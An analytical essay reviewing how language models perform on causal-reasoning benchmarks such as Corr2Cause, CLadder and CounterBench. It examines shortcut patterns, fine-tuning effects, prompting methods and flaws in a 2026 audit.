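Jin and colleagues wrote a program that generated every graph with two to six variables, treating graphs that differ only in their labels as the same graph. This produced 6,325 graphs in 2,376 equivalence classes. For each class, the program wrote out the correlations and independences and made six kinds of claim about each pair of variables: that one directly causes the other, that one indirectly causes the other (each in both directions), that they have a common cause, and that they have a common effect. It marked a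 claim valid only if the claim held in every graph in the class. The program produced 207,972 items, and the researchers set aside 1,162 of them for testing.

"Invalid" therefore means that a claim might be false, not that it is false. In the table, "C directly causes B" counts as invalid even though it is true in two of the three graphs.

The indirect claims are poorly worded because they don't match the researchers' definition of an indirect cause, which excludes direct causes. Suppose it follows from the premise that A causes D both directly and through C. The claim "A causes something else which causes D" is then true, but under that definition the answer key should mark it invalid, so a model that read the claim literally would be marked wrong.

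### What the early scores meant

Only about 15% of the test items are valid, so a model that always answers "invalid" is right about 85% of the time. For this reason the researchers relied on the F1 score instead of accuracy. It combines precision, the share of accepted claims that are valid, with recall, the share of valid claims that the model accepts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

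Always answering "invalid" earns an F1 of 0. Always answering "valid" gives a precision of 15.23% and a recall of 100%, and so an F1 of 26.43 on a scale of 0 to 100. These are the scores from 2023:

| Model or strategy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "invalid" | n/a | 0 | 0 | 84.77 |
| Always "valid" | 15.23 | 100 | 26.43 | 15.23 |
| GPT-4 | 20.92 | 47.66 | 29.08 | 64.60 |
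| BART MNLI | 31.59 | 35.38 | 33.38 | 78.50 |

BART MNLI, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored highest of the 17 models that had no training on the task. GPT-4 scored less than three points more than it would have by always answering "valid". The researchers compared the models with a random baseline of 20.38, which is too low. The baseline's recall shows that it accepted only about a third of the claims, while accepting each claim with a 50% chance would score about 23. LLaMA-7B beat the random baseline with 26.81 by accepting nearly every claim.

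GPT-4 rejected every claim of direct causation. It accepted about 86% of the claims that two variables had a common cause, including every valid one and most of the invalid ones. Someone who had memorised the slogan "correlation is not causation" might also deny direct causes and suspect a common cause everywhere.

### Learning the surface of a test

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) 17 models on the roughly 206,000 items not set aside for testing and development. The best, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, reached an F1 of 94.74. Next they altered the test items without changing the correct answers. When they reworded the claims, for example from "directly causes" to "directly affects", its F1 fell to 55.45. When they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X, it fell to 67.87. All the fine-tuned models scored lower on both altered tests.

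RoBERTa had evidently learned something about the wording of the items, which sometimes predicted the answer. Only about 7% of the claims in the form "B is a cause for A, but not a direct one" were valid, so a model could do well on them by always rejecting that phrase. RoBERTa did better than that on the original items, identifying all the valid claims of this form, but after the renaming it identified only 18% of them. It seems to have defaulted to rejecting the phrase when the familiar letters were gone.

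The letters may have been another clue. The program drew arrows only from earlier variables to later ones, and the researchers describe no step that shuffled the letters afterwards. If there was none, "D directly causes B" could never be valid, because the graph behind the item would contradict it. A model could then reject half of all claims about direction without reading the correlations. Renaming A, B, C to Z, Y, X reverses the alphabetical order, which would mislead a model that had learned to use it. RoBERTa can't have relied entirely on that order, since it still scored about 74 on direct causes after the renaming.

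Even the lower scores are well above what always answering "valid" would earn, so some of what RoBERTa learned carried over. But the model had not mastered the rules, despite scoring 94.74 on fresh items from the same program. Other kinds of training may do better. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that a model trained on the CauGym benchmark generalised well to four other causal benchmarks.

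### Walking a model through the algorithm

Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, tried to improve performance without further training. Their method, PC-SubQ, replaces the original question with eight smaller ones. The model draws a line between every pair of variables, erases some lines, finds the colliders (which takes four questions), directs the remaining lines where it can, and judges the claim. Each question comes with worked examples and only the earlier answers the model needs, not its earlier reasoning. One item takes 16 calls to the model.

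PC-SubQ gave the highest F1 with each of the five models tested. With Google's PaLM 2 it scored 64, compared with 30 for a prompt containing worked examples of the whole problem. It also beat a prompt that only suggested using the PC algorithm, so just naming the algorithm did little for these models. Changing the letters in PC-SubQ's worked examples did not change PaLM 2's score, and rewording the examples lowered it only slightly.

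PaLM 2's accuracy was close to 100% on items with two to four variables and dropped with five or six. But in this version of the test set, every item with two or four variables was invalid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have done as well on those items.

PC-SubQ also omits part of the algorithm, in that it has a model direct the remaining lines to avoid new colliders but not to avoid cycles. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) discuss a five-variable item where this matters in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*. In this item, A causes C, C causes D, and a line links A and D. The line must point to D, since an arrow from D to A would complete a cycle, so D is a common effect of A and C. A model that followed PC-SubQ's steps perfectly would leave the line undirected and could wrongly reject the claim that A and C have a common effect.

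### Does the model or the prompt deserve the credit?

Newer models need much less help. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. It tried a single prompt that listed the stages of the PC algorithm without worked examples, and a series of four prompts, one for each stage. *Structured Thinking Matters* (Sun, Nogueira and Silva, 2025) either asked a model the plain question or had it write down a graph first. The 2026 study by Sun and colleagues compared explaining the PC algorithm in one prompt with having the model write the graph in a fixed format and then judge the claim in a second turn. The table gives F1 scores.

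| Model | Plain question | Method in one prompt | In stages, or with a written graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 29.1 | – | – |
| PaLM 2 (2024) | – | – | 64 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 32.7 | – | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | – | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini (2025) | – | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | – | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | – | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | – | 85.4 | 88.6 |

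The scores for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 come from an older test set of 2,246 items that still contained duplicates, but the share of valid items is almost the same in the newer set. The 2026 models are small or mid-sized, so the best current models probably do better.

One argument for crediting the prompt is that Qwen3.5-27B's F1 fell from 86.4 to 36.2 when Sun and colleagues removed the PC instructions and asked it only to produce a causal analysis before answering. The model was too cautious rather than guessing, since the reported figures imply that it accepted 52 claims and was right about 42 of them, but missed 138 other valid ones.

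Some of that caution is defensible. Even the short item about A, B and C has no valid conclusion unless we assume faithfulness, because two effects might cancel exactly. The plain question doesn't include this assumption, but the PC instructions do, along with the rule that a claim must hold in every equivalent graph. So part of the improvement may come from learning what counts as a valid answer rather than how to find one. Researchers could measure that part by giving a model those conventions without the algorithm.

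There is also evidence that the models had already learned the algorithm. The one-prompt instructions in the 2026 study contain a mistake, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The instructions call for a collider whenever two unlinked variables both link to a third, but omit the check on which variables had to be held fixed. Following them literally would make C a common effect in the second worked item, where it can't be. Yet 84% of the claims that Qwen3.5-27B accepted under these instructions were valid, presumably because it corrected the rule using what it had already learned.

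Writing down the graph raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 4 to 13 points in three repeated runs, and it seems to help by giving the model somewhere to keep its intermediate results. The corrected collider rule in the longer instructions probably doesn't explain the gain, because a closely related model did no better when it received those instructions without having to write a graph. A second turn isn't enough either, since Qwen3.5-27B scored 67.6 when it wrote its analysis as ordinary prose and 73.0 when it answered directly in the same comparison.

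The model also uses the graph it is shown. When the researchers hid the list of correlations and substituted a different valid graph that reversed the right answer, the model changed its answer in 173 of 192 cases. When they only reordered the entries, it changed its answer in two cases.

The difference is clearest on larger problems. On 300 items with seven variables, one more than Corr2Cause allows, Qwen3.5-27B had an F1 of 28.4 with the one-prompt method and 91.9 with a written graph. Half of these items were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored 67, and the F1 scores aren't comparable with those on the original test. Recall, which doesn't depend on the balance of valid and invalid items, fell from 72% on the original test to 18% with the one-prompt method but stayed at about 87% with the written graph. Qwen3.5-27B therefore meets Yang and colleagues' standard that one more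 variable should hardly matter only when it writes the graph down.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain these results. The original items and their answers have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them. But a model that had memorised the answers would not have depended so heavily on the PC instructions, and it could not have memorised the seven-variable items. With a written graph, Qwen3.5-27B also scored 82.8 with renamed variables and 84.2 with reworded claims, close to its 86.4 on the original items. The same changes had lowered RoBERTa's score by 27 and 39 points.

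Reasoning mode matters too, though not always in the expected direction. Turning it off cost Qwen3.5-27B 14 points with the written graph, but the smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored five points higher without it. (On modified CLadder questions, Clarke and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 76% to 92%.)

I would attribute most of the deduction to the model, since no outside program supplies any of the answers and the instructions no longer have to demonstrate each step. But the method still comes from the prompt. An analyst who already knows to ask for the PC algorithm could run it directly, so the more useful ability would be recognising, without being told, that a problem calls for it. Qwen3-32B, the only reasoning model in the table that was given the plain question, scored 32.7.

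### Would people do any better?

Most people have never heard of the PC algorithm and would probably do badly on a six-variable item. Yang and colleagues object to tests that label variables only with letters for this reason. Jin and colleagues give no human scores, but people make mistakes on simpler problems. In a survey in *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (2020), 46% of 200 participants agreed that a scatterplot implied causation because it showed a correlation, and only 8.5% objected that correlation is not causation.

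In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) compared people with four language models on small problems in which several causes share one effect. GPT-3.5's answers were often nonsensical, but GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude often came closer than people did to the answers that probability theory prescribes.

The objection is a good reply to anyone who takes GPT-4's score of 29.08 as proof that it couldn't think about causes at all, since by that reasoning many people can't either. It is a weaker defence of the claim that GPT-4 could do formal causal inference, because people who fail these items can't do it either, at least until someone teaches them. Language models have also had an advantage over untrained people, because textbooks and websites describe the PC algorithm.

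The objection does not excuse the fine-tuned models either. RoBERTa had over 200,000 practice items, and a person who had learned to solve them with the letters A, B and C could still solve them with Z, Y and X. In a fairer comparison with the newer models, people would get the same instructions, some practice, and a pencil and paper for drawing the graph.

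## Calculating causal effects from a described model

CLadder gives a model a causal graph and some probabilities and asks it to work out what they imply, whereas Corr2Cause asks it to find the graph from correlations. Zhijing Jin and a partly different team published CLadder in December 2023, and more than 20 other evaluations of language models have since used its data. In an audit published in October 2026, Clarke and colleagues argue that recent models most likely score well because they have seen CLadder questions in training and learned superficial patterns from them. The audit shows that a program can do well on CLadder without any causal reasoning, but it is much less convincing on whether language models do well that way.

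### How CLadder makes a question

CLadder is a program that generates questions. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) lists CLadder's parts as a causal graph with only yes-or-no variables, a query about that graph, an engine that computes the answer, and a template that turns the problem into English.

Here is an invented item of the same kind. Coffee affects whether students study late and whether they pass an exam, and studying late also affects whether they pass. Nothing else matters. Of the students who drink coffee, 80% study late, compared with 20% of the others. These are the pass rates:

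| | Without coffee | With coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't study late | 30% | 20% |
| Studies late | 70% | 60% |

The question is whether coffee makes students more likely to pass, disregarding its effect through late studying. It doesn't. If students started drinking coffee but kept their old study habits, the pass rate would fall by ten points in both rows, so the natural direct effect is a ten-point drop.

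The natural indirect effect is the effect of coffee through studying. Without coffee, students pass 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38% of the time. If they still drank no coffee but studied as much as coffee drinkers do, they would pass 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62% of the time, a gain of 24 points. With coffee, students pass 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 52% of the time, so the average treatment effect is plus 14 points. A model that computes the average treatment effect when the question is about the direct effect will wrongly answer yes.

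CLadder has ten types of question. The table explains them using the coffee example and the gas grill from earlier, and gives the number of each type among the 9,866 new questions that Clarke and colleagues generated for their audit.

| Type | What it asks | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability | How likely are students to pass overall? | 1,200 |
| Correlation | Do coffee drinkers pass more often? | 1,200 |
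| Average treatment effect | Would giving everyone coffee raise the pass rate? | 1,200 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | Did coffee help the students who drank it? | 1,200 |
| Natural direct effect | Does coffee help, apart from its effect on studying? | 1,200 |
| Natural indirect effect | Does coffee help by making students study? | 1,200 |
| Explaining away | If a grill is cold, does learning that the gas is on make it less likely that someone pressed the igniter? | 1,200 |
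| Deterministic counterfactual | Under fixed rules, would the outcome have occurred if something had been different? | 960 |
| Collider bias | Does a correlation among cold grills mean that the gas affects the igniter? | 432 |
| Backdoor adjustment | Should an analyst compare people within groups or overall? | 74 |

### Scores since 2023

Random guessing gets half the answers right. On the audit's questions, GPT-3.5 scored 55.5% and a June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 71.0%. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 81.4% without reasoning mode and 94.7% with it. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.4% without reasoning mode and 93.5% with it.

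Reasoning mode helped GPT-5.5 much more on correlations and deterministic counterfactuals than on average treatment effects. Its accuracy rose from 70.5% to 94.2% on correlations and from 70.1% to 94.0% on deterministic counterfactuals. On average treatment effects, it was already 96.2% without reasoning mode and rose to 99.6% with it. This is roughly what we would expect if reasoning mode lets the model work through calculations that it can't reliably do in one step.

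In *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets*, Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 CLadder questions, in versions with ordinary, mismatched and invented words. Averaged over the three versions, DeepSeek R1 scored 88.1%, o3-mini 86.8% and GPT-4o 82.0%. In the audit, a slightly later version of GPT-4o scored 70.6%. The two samples differ, but the prompt may matter too, since Shrestha and colleagues asked for the yes-or-no answer at the end, so the model could write out its working first.

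They also read 100 wrong answers from GPT-4o and 100 from the smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o misunderstood the question in 42 cases, used the wrong formula in 27, answered without calculating in 23 and misread the figures in 8. GPT-4o mini skipped the calculation more often, in 40 cases.

In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote a short program for DoWhy, a software library for causal inference, and used the program's estimate to answer the question. Its average score rose from 82.0% to 90.8%, and its score on third-rung questions with ordinary words rose from 70.1% to 92.5%. The prompt included three example programs, and DoWhy did the computation, but GPT-4o still had to turn each new story into variables, arrows and a quantity to estimate. It could hardly have done that by comparing two numbers in the text.

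### The patterns in the questions

Clarke and colleagues found that the shortcut described earlier for average treatment effects, comparing the first two probabilities, works almost as well for the effect of treatment on the treated. Some average treatment effect questions give as many as seven probabilities, but the first two are nearly always enough to answer them.

The stories create a second pattern. CLadder has 37 stories with ordinary words. In its "easy" questions, each cause in a story always pushes its effect in the same direction, and the "hard" questions systematically reverse these directions. Within either set, someone who knows the story can often predict the answer without looking at the figures. GPT-5.5 in reasoning mode doesn't seem to do this, because it scored 94.2% on the original easy questions and 94.5% on the hard ones. If it had relied on each story's usual direction,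 it should have scored lower on the hard questions.

The third involves colliders. When two variables only share an effect, neither influences the other, whatever the probabilities are. The average treatment effect of one on the other is therefore always zero, and a model can read this off the graph. A model that did so would be reasoning correctly, since d-separation is a method for reading independence off a graph, although Clarke and colleagues count this as a shortcut.

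CLadder's collider bias questions are a clearer failure. The program gives a correlation but never uses it to determine the answer, which is always no if the question is whether one variable affects the other, and always yes if it is whether one variable does *not* affect the other. These answers are right, because a correlation that appears only when we hold a collider fixed isn't evidence of an effect. But there are no matching questions in which the correlation does reflect an effect, so a model can answer every question correctly from the wording alone.

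Comparing two probabilities is also the correct method when nothing confounds the treatment and the outcome. In the coffee example, 52% of coffee drinkers pass and 38% of the others do, so the average treatment effect is 14 percentage points. A careful reasoner would check the graph for confounders first and then make the same comparison as the shortcut. CLadder's fault is that skipping this check almost never leads to a wrong answer. To fix this, it would need many more cases like the treatment example, where the raw comparison gets the direction of the effect wrong.

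### A classifier that can't see the graph

To test how well a program could do using only such patterns, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard classifier that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. Its inputs were the length of the question, the number of probabilities in it, the first, second and last of these probabilities, some comparisons and products of those three, and whether the question contained certain words and phrases, such as "increase", "less likely" and "disregard the mediation effect". They did not give it the text or a graph.

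After training on questions with known answers, it scored 87% on questions outside the training set. It scored 100% on collider bias, 99.0% on the effect of treatment on the treated and 96.8% on average treatment effects. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues had earlier looked for surface linguistic features that predicted answers, and concluded that CLadder was among the benchmarks least vulnerable to shortcuts.

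Some of the forest's information is more than superficial, because its inputs include products of the stated probabilities, and some of these appear in the correct formula. The overall pass rate, for example, is the sum of two products, each a group's pass rate multiplied by its share of the students. But the forest has only a number's position to indicate what it refers to, so its score suggests that a system can reach 87% on CLadder without understanding the graph.

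Language models can also learn the patterns. Clarke and colleagues chose four open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, that probably had not seen CLadder in training. The models initially scored between 52.1% and 63.9%. After fine-tuning on 2,000 of the public questions, all four scored above 80% on newly generated ones, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. The training rewarded only the final answer, with no written steps. The small models improved about as fast as the large ones, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that the models were learning something superficial.

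That seems plausible, although the models could also have learned the right calculation for some types of question. Testing them on new questions from the same generator can't show which explanation is correct. Either way, training on public data can raise a model's score from near chance to 94%, so a high score from a model with unknown training data needs other evidence to support it.

Models may well have practised on CLadder-style questions. Clarke and colleagues mention a report that o4-mini produced CLadder-style output without any prompting. Shrestha and colleagues found no evidence that their 13 models had memorised CLadder questions, but a model can learn the patterns without remembering any individual question.

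### Deleting what the answer depends on

If a model calculates its answers, removing information that the calculation needs should lower its score. Clarke and colleagues first deleted the opening statement of background conditions, then the description of the graph, and then both. Across five leading models, these deletions lowered scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

This is less damning than it looks. Without the graph, nobody can rule out that coffee drinkers differ from other students in some way that affects their results, but about a quarter of the questions ask for marginal probabilities or correlations, which can be calculated from the probabilities alone. The audit's questions also use ordinary words, so a model could often guess the missing graph, for example that late studying may affect exam results. Making the same deletions in questions with invented words would be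 a better test, because a model couldn't fill in the graph from what it knows.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them from the questions. Nobody can calculate the answers without the deleted probabilities, so the researchers expected accuracy to fall to 50%. Accuracy fell but stayed 11 to 21 percentage points above 50%, and they conclude that the models are unlikely to be performing formal causal reasoning.

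But someone who can't calculate an answer can still make a good guess. Suppose a question depends on which of two probabilities is larger, and we see only that one is 80%. The other is probably lower. If both were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, independently of each other, we would be right 75% of the time by guessing that the one we see is larger when it's above 50% and smaller when it's below. The models scored lower than that, at 61% to 71%. CLadder's probabilities aren't distributed exactly this way, but the example shows that 50% is the wrong standard.

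Even if all the probabilities were removed, a model could still use what it knows about the story, and the collider bias questions would keep their fixed answers. Ideally, a model would say that an incomplete question has no determinable answer, and it is fair to criticise the models if they had that option and didn't take it. But a model that guesses well on incomplete questions may still have solved the complete ones properly. The drop in accuracy also shows that the models were using the probabilities in some way.

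Replacing information would reveal more than deleting it. When Sun and colleagues substituted a graph that reversed the right answer to a Corr2Cause item, the model usually changed its answer to match. On CLadder, one could keep every number in the treatment example but make severity a consequence of treatment instead of a cause. The model's answer should then change if it uses the graph, but not if it only compares numbers.

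Clarke and colleagues also tested how deleting single tokens (words or word fragments) affected GPT-5.2's answers to marginal probability questions. They asked each question 100 times in full and 100 times with each token missing. On one question, the model was always right when given the full text, but almost always wrong when "hard" was removed from "hard-working". On another question, nearly identical apart from the variable names, it was right only 8% of the time when given the full text, and removing any of several unimportant tokens raised this to almost 100%.

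A model that was adding up probabilities correctly wouldn't behave like this. But the test appears to have used GPT-5.2 without reasoning mode, where it gets 74.9% of marginal probability questions right. With reasoning mode it gets 99.1% right, so it can't be relying on anything so fragile. The deletions are good evidence against trusting the model's answers without reasoning mode, but they aren't much evidence about its answers with it.

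### Did the models learn the shortcuts?

If language models' scores come from patterns learned from CLadder, the models should score highest on the question types where those patterns are strongest. The audit's scores for individual question types, given as percentages, provide a way to check this.

| | Average treatment effect | Effect on the treated | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactual |
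|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.8 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 98.5 | 74.3 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, before fine-tuning | 97.3 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 99.6 | 88.6 | 58.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 99.6 | 88.6 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 99.1 | 88.3 | 69.7 | 93.4 |

The first column suggests that models can compare the two numbers without having learned to do so from CLadder. This version of GPT-4 came out six months before CLadder and got 98.5% of the average treatment effects right. OLMo, which Clarke and colleagues chose because it had probably not seen CLadder, got 97.3%.

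Collider bias questions have the simplest pattern, since the wording alone determines the answer. Yet GPT-5.2 got only 58.6% of them right in reasoning mode, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 69.7%. These low scores are odd if the models absorbed CLadder's patterns in training. The wording may be partly responsible. One of the phrases that Clarke and colleagues gave the random forest was "does it mean", and a correlation among cold grills arguably doesn't *mean* either that the gas affects the igniter or that it doesn't. A model could defensibly answer no to both versions, and it would then score about 50%, as OLMo did.

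The three reasoning models also score almost the same on the effect of treatment on the treated, about ten points below the forest, so they can't be following the forest's rule consistently. They might all be making the same mistake, or disagreeing with the answer key on the same questions. Comparing their answers question by question would show whether the errors overlap, and someone could then check those questions by hand.

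The deterministic counterfactuals are the strongest evidence against the audit's explanation. The random forest scored 48.6% on them, slightly worse than chance, while GPT-5.5 in reasoning mode scored 94.0%, so GPT-5.5 isn't using the patterns the forest found. It could still be using some other pattern, but a second classifier, which Clarke and colleagues trained on a numerical summary of each question's text, scored 51.7%, which is some evidence against this.

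So the audit's most likely explanation doesn't fit its own data very well, but this doesn't establish that the models handle confounding properly. GPT-5.5 scored 99.6% on average treatment effects, where a simple comparison nearly always gives the right answer. That comparison fails on too few CLadder questions for the benchmark to test whether GPT-5.5 would notice that treated patients were sicker to begin with.

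### Chance-level scores on CounterBench

Finally, Clarke and colleagues argue that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to a similar test. They used CounterBench, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions by Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025). All the commercial models they tried, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the most advanced models can't do simple counterfactual reasoning.

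The questions aren't hard. Each describes a chain of five to nine events with invented names such as "Ziklo", and the rules involve no probabilities. In one template from Chen and colleagues, X and V1 together cause V2, V2 causes V3, and so on up to Y. Given that V1 was observed, the model must say whether Y would occur without X. V2 needs both X and V1, so without X, neither V2 nor any later event occurs. The answer is no, as long as nothing else can cause Y. Other templates change two events at once or add a confounder. Chen and colleagues also had people evaluate the questions.

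Half the answers in the key are yes and half are no, within each type of question and at each length. This is good design because it favors neither answer, but a model that always gives the same answer still scores exactly 50%. Chen and colleagues saw this happen with GPT-4o mini, among others, which gave a single answer to every question in four of the five types. A score of 50% can therefore mean either that a model gave one answer throughout, perhaps because of the prompt, or that it tried each question and failed.

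A model's score depends heavily on the prompt. In Chen and colleagues' original tests, GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a standard prompt that gave no special instructions. On the same questions, it scored 75.8% with CausalCoT, a prompt from the CLadder paper that takes the model through six steps, such as extracting the graph and identifying the type of question. The first score therefore understated what GPT-4o could do. With Chen and colleagues' own method, CoIn, several models reached nearly 90%. CoIn has the model list the causal links, apply the hypothetical change, follow its consequences one event at a time and then check the chain.

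Clarke and colleagues used a prompt that asked for a one-word answer. Models without reasoning mode therefore couldn't work through a chain of up to nine events before answering, so a score near 50% is unsurprising. The prompt doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% with reasoning mode on, since it could have worked through the chain first. In the same mode, GPT-5.5 got 94.0% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals right.

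Other researchers have got very different results from the same model. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran six recent models on CounterBench to compare it with their own benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest at 85.7%, GPT-5.5 scored 83.6%, and the lowest score was 76.7%. Wang and colleagues don't say what prompt they used for CounterBench, but a model that was unable to do the task could not score 83.6% with any prompt. Scores this high also suggest that the answer key is mostly right.

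Something probably went wrong in how the audit ran or scored this test. Models released years apart, with and without reasoning mode, all scored within three points of 50%, which is suspicious. A scrambled answer key would produce this pattern, but if Clarke and colleagues used the same key for the random forest, its score would also have dropped to 50%. They may have sent the questions or read the replies incorrectly, or the models may have given the same answer nearly every time. Counting each model's yes and no answers would be an easy first check. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these scores aren't evidence that the models' success on CLadder fails to transfer.

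The forest's 79.1% is also strange, because CounterBench consists entirely of deterministic counterfactuals, the one type of CLadder question on which the forest did no better than chance. It can't have learned how to solve them from CLadder. More likely, CounterBench has shortcuts that happen to match something the forest had learned. All four printed templates that include a complete question ask whether Y would occur without some earlier event, and all four have the answer no. The questions with the answer yes must differ somehow, perhaps by asking whether Y would *not* occur, or what would happen with X instead of without it. If so, words such as "not" and "instead of", which were among the forest's inputs, could be enough to predict many of the answers.

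The open models that Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned on 4,000 CLadder questions scored between 59.2% and 71.5% on CounterBench, while the original models scored just over 50%. The fine-tuning taught them something that helped on another benchmark, but this could be a little counterfactual reasoning or the same accidental cues that helped the forest.

### Three ways to improve generated tests

Clarke and colleagues propose three remedies for tests whose questions come from a program.

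The first is a generator so realistic that any pattern in its questions also holds in the real world, which would make those patterns useful to learn. They consider this unlikely to work unless the generator draws directly on real systems. Such a generator would also make it harder to distinguish causal inference from causal recall, since a model that knows how real hospitals assign treatments could often guess the answer.

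The second is to keep both the generator and its questions private, so that no model can be trained on them. This is probably the most reliable protection against exposure, but it makes flaws harder for outsiders to find. Clarke and colleagues found several of CLadder's flaws by reading its code, and nobody outside the original team could have done so if the code had been secret. A private generator can also have shortcuts that work without training on its questions, just as comparing two probabilities works on CLadder for models that have never seen it.

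Their third remedy is to train a simple model on the public data and report its score alongside the language models' scores. This takes little effort, and I think every generated benchmark should do it. A reader who knows that a random forest gets 87% on CLadder will be less impressed by a language model's 90%. The comparison is more informative when broken down by question type, because the overall scores (87% for the forest and 94.7% for GPT-5.5) hide a 45-point gap between the two on deterministic counterfactuals.

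Some of CLadder's patterns seem easier to remove through better design than Clarke and colleagues suggest. The program could generate more confounded cases in which the raw comparison gives the wrong answer, and it could pair each collider bias question with one in which the correlation reflects a real effect. Benchmark designers could also train a random forest on each draft of the test, see which types of question it answers well, and add counterexamples until it does no better than chance.

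## Removing familiar words and familiar texts

Many CLadder questions tell everyday stories, so a model may answer from what it knows about vaccines or smoking instead of from the figures in the question. Researchers block this recall in two main ways. They either keep the causal problem and remove the familiar words, or keep ordinary language and ask about texts published after the model's training data ended. Scores have dropped sharply with both methods. The researchers read this as support for the causal-parrot view that models mostly repeat what they have read, but in both cases something other than recall could explain much of the drop.

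### Replacing names with symbols

Yu and Zhou (2026) used the first method in *Caliper*. Their program takes the list of variable names that comes with each CLadder question, numbers the names in the order they appear, and replaces each with a symbol, so "smoking" becomes X1 and "cancer" becomes X2. The program also replaces plurals, and it replaces longer names first so that "tar deposit" gets a single symbol. It doesn't change the percentages or words such as "probability" and "increase".

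Renaming the variables in a question is meant to leave the causal graph, the probabilities and the right answer unchanged. A reasoner that uses only the causal information therefore gives the same answer to both versions, while a model that relies on familiar words should do worse on the renamed one. The same logic applied when researchers renamed the letters in Corr2Cause, although those letters were familiar from fine-tuning rather than from everyday life.

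In one example, an alarm rings for 42% of people who don't drink coffee and 66% of people who do. The original question is "Will drinking coffee increase the chance of ringing alarm?" The renamed version is "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" Qwen2.5-14B answered the original correctly with 100% confidence and the renamed version incorrectly with 55% confidence.

This renaming hid familiar words but also introduced errors. The program replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so the figures still describe people who "drink coffee" while the question is about "X2 coffee". A reader has to infer that these are the same thing. The error is worse in another printed example, where freckles are X3 in the figures but the question is about X2, which stands for "treatment". The official answer therefore no longer fits the question.

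Yu and Zhou picked these examples because the model's confidence fell most on them, so damaged questions may be rarer in the test as a whole. They acknowledge that some renamed questions are mildly ungrammatical but don't think this explains the results. It would have been safer to have CLadder's own generator write each question from scratch with symbols in place of names.

### The drop on CLadder

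The researchers tested five small models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, and nine larger ones, with 70 billion or more. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Models and questions | Original | Renamed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, association | 50.8 | 51.2 | −0.4 |
| Small, intervention | 61.8 | 54.2 | 7.6 |
| Small, counterfactual | 56.0 | 53.4 | 2.7 |
| Larger, intervention | 64.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 |

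Yu and Zhou argue that if the symbols had simply made the questions harder to read, scores would have fallen on association questions too. But the small models got only 50.8% of those right to begin with, and guessing would get 50%, so their scores could hardly have fallen.

The same problem affects their main check. CLadder has a set of questions that already use invented words, and renaming the variables in these should make no difference to a model that relies on familiar words. The small models' average on the intervention questions changed by less than a tenth of a point, as expected, but these models were already near chance on them before the renaming. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to every one, and Mistral-7B answered "yes" to 92%. An invented noun is also easy to swap for a symbol without damaging the sentence, so the lack of a drop here fits with bad grammar having caused the drop elsewhere.

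The low scores on invented words support Yu and Zhou's view better than the lack of a drop does. Although the questions with invented words were grammatical, the small models did worse on them than on questions about coffee and vaccines. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that familiar words were helping.

It is less clear how they helped. Accuracy fell most on average treatment effects, from 72.0% to 61.3%. Yu and Zhou point out that these questions resemble claims a model could have memorised, such as "smoking causes cancer". But these were also the only intervention questions on which the small models scored far above chance. The shortcut of comparing two percentages works only if the model can tell which percentage belongs to which condition, and "X2 coffee" makes that harder.

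The breakdown by story is also inconclusive. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points on stories about vaccines and 12.1 on stories about smoking, where people have strong expectations about cause and effect, and rose by 8.8 points on stories about water. But it also fell by 18.5 points on stories about penguins, where few people would predict such expectations, and rose slightly on stories about taxes, where many people have them.

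A better test would split the questions by whether the official answer agrees with common sense. Recalling that vaccines prevent disease helps a model when the figures in the question agree with that and hurts it when they don't. If the model relies on such recall, renaming should lower its score on the first kind of question and raise it on the second. If renaming only makes the questions confusing, both scores should fall.

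### Models that work through the problem

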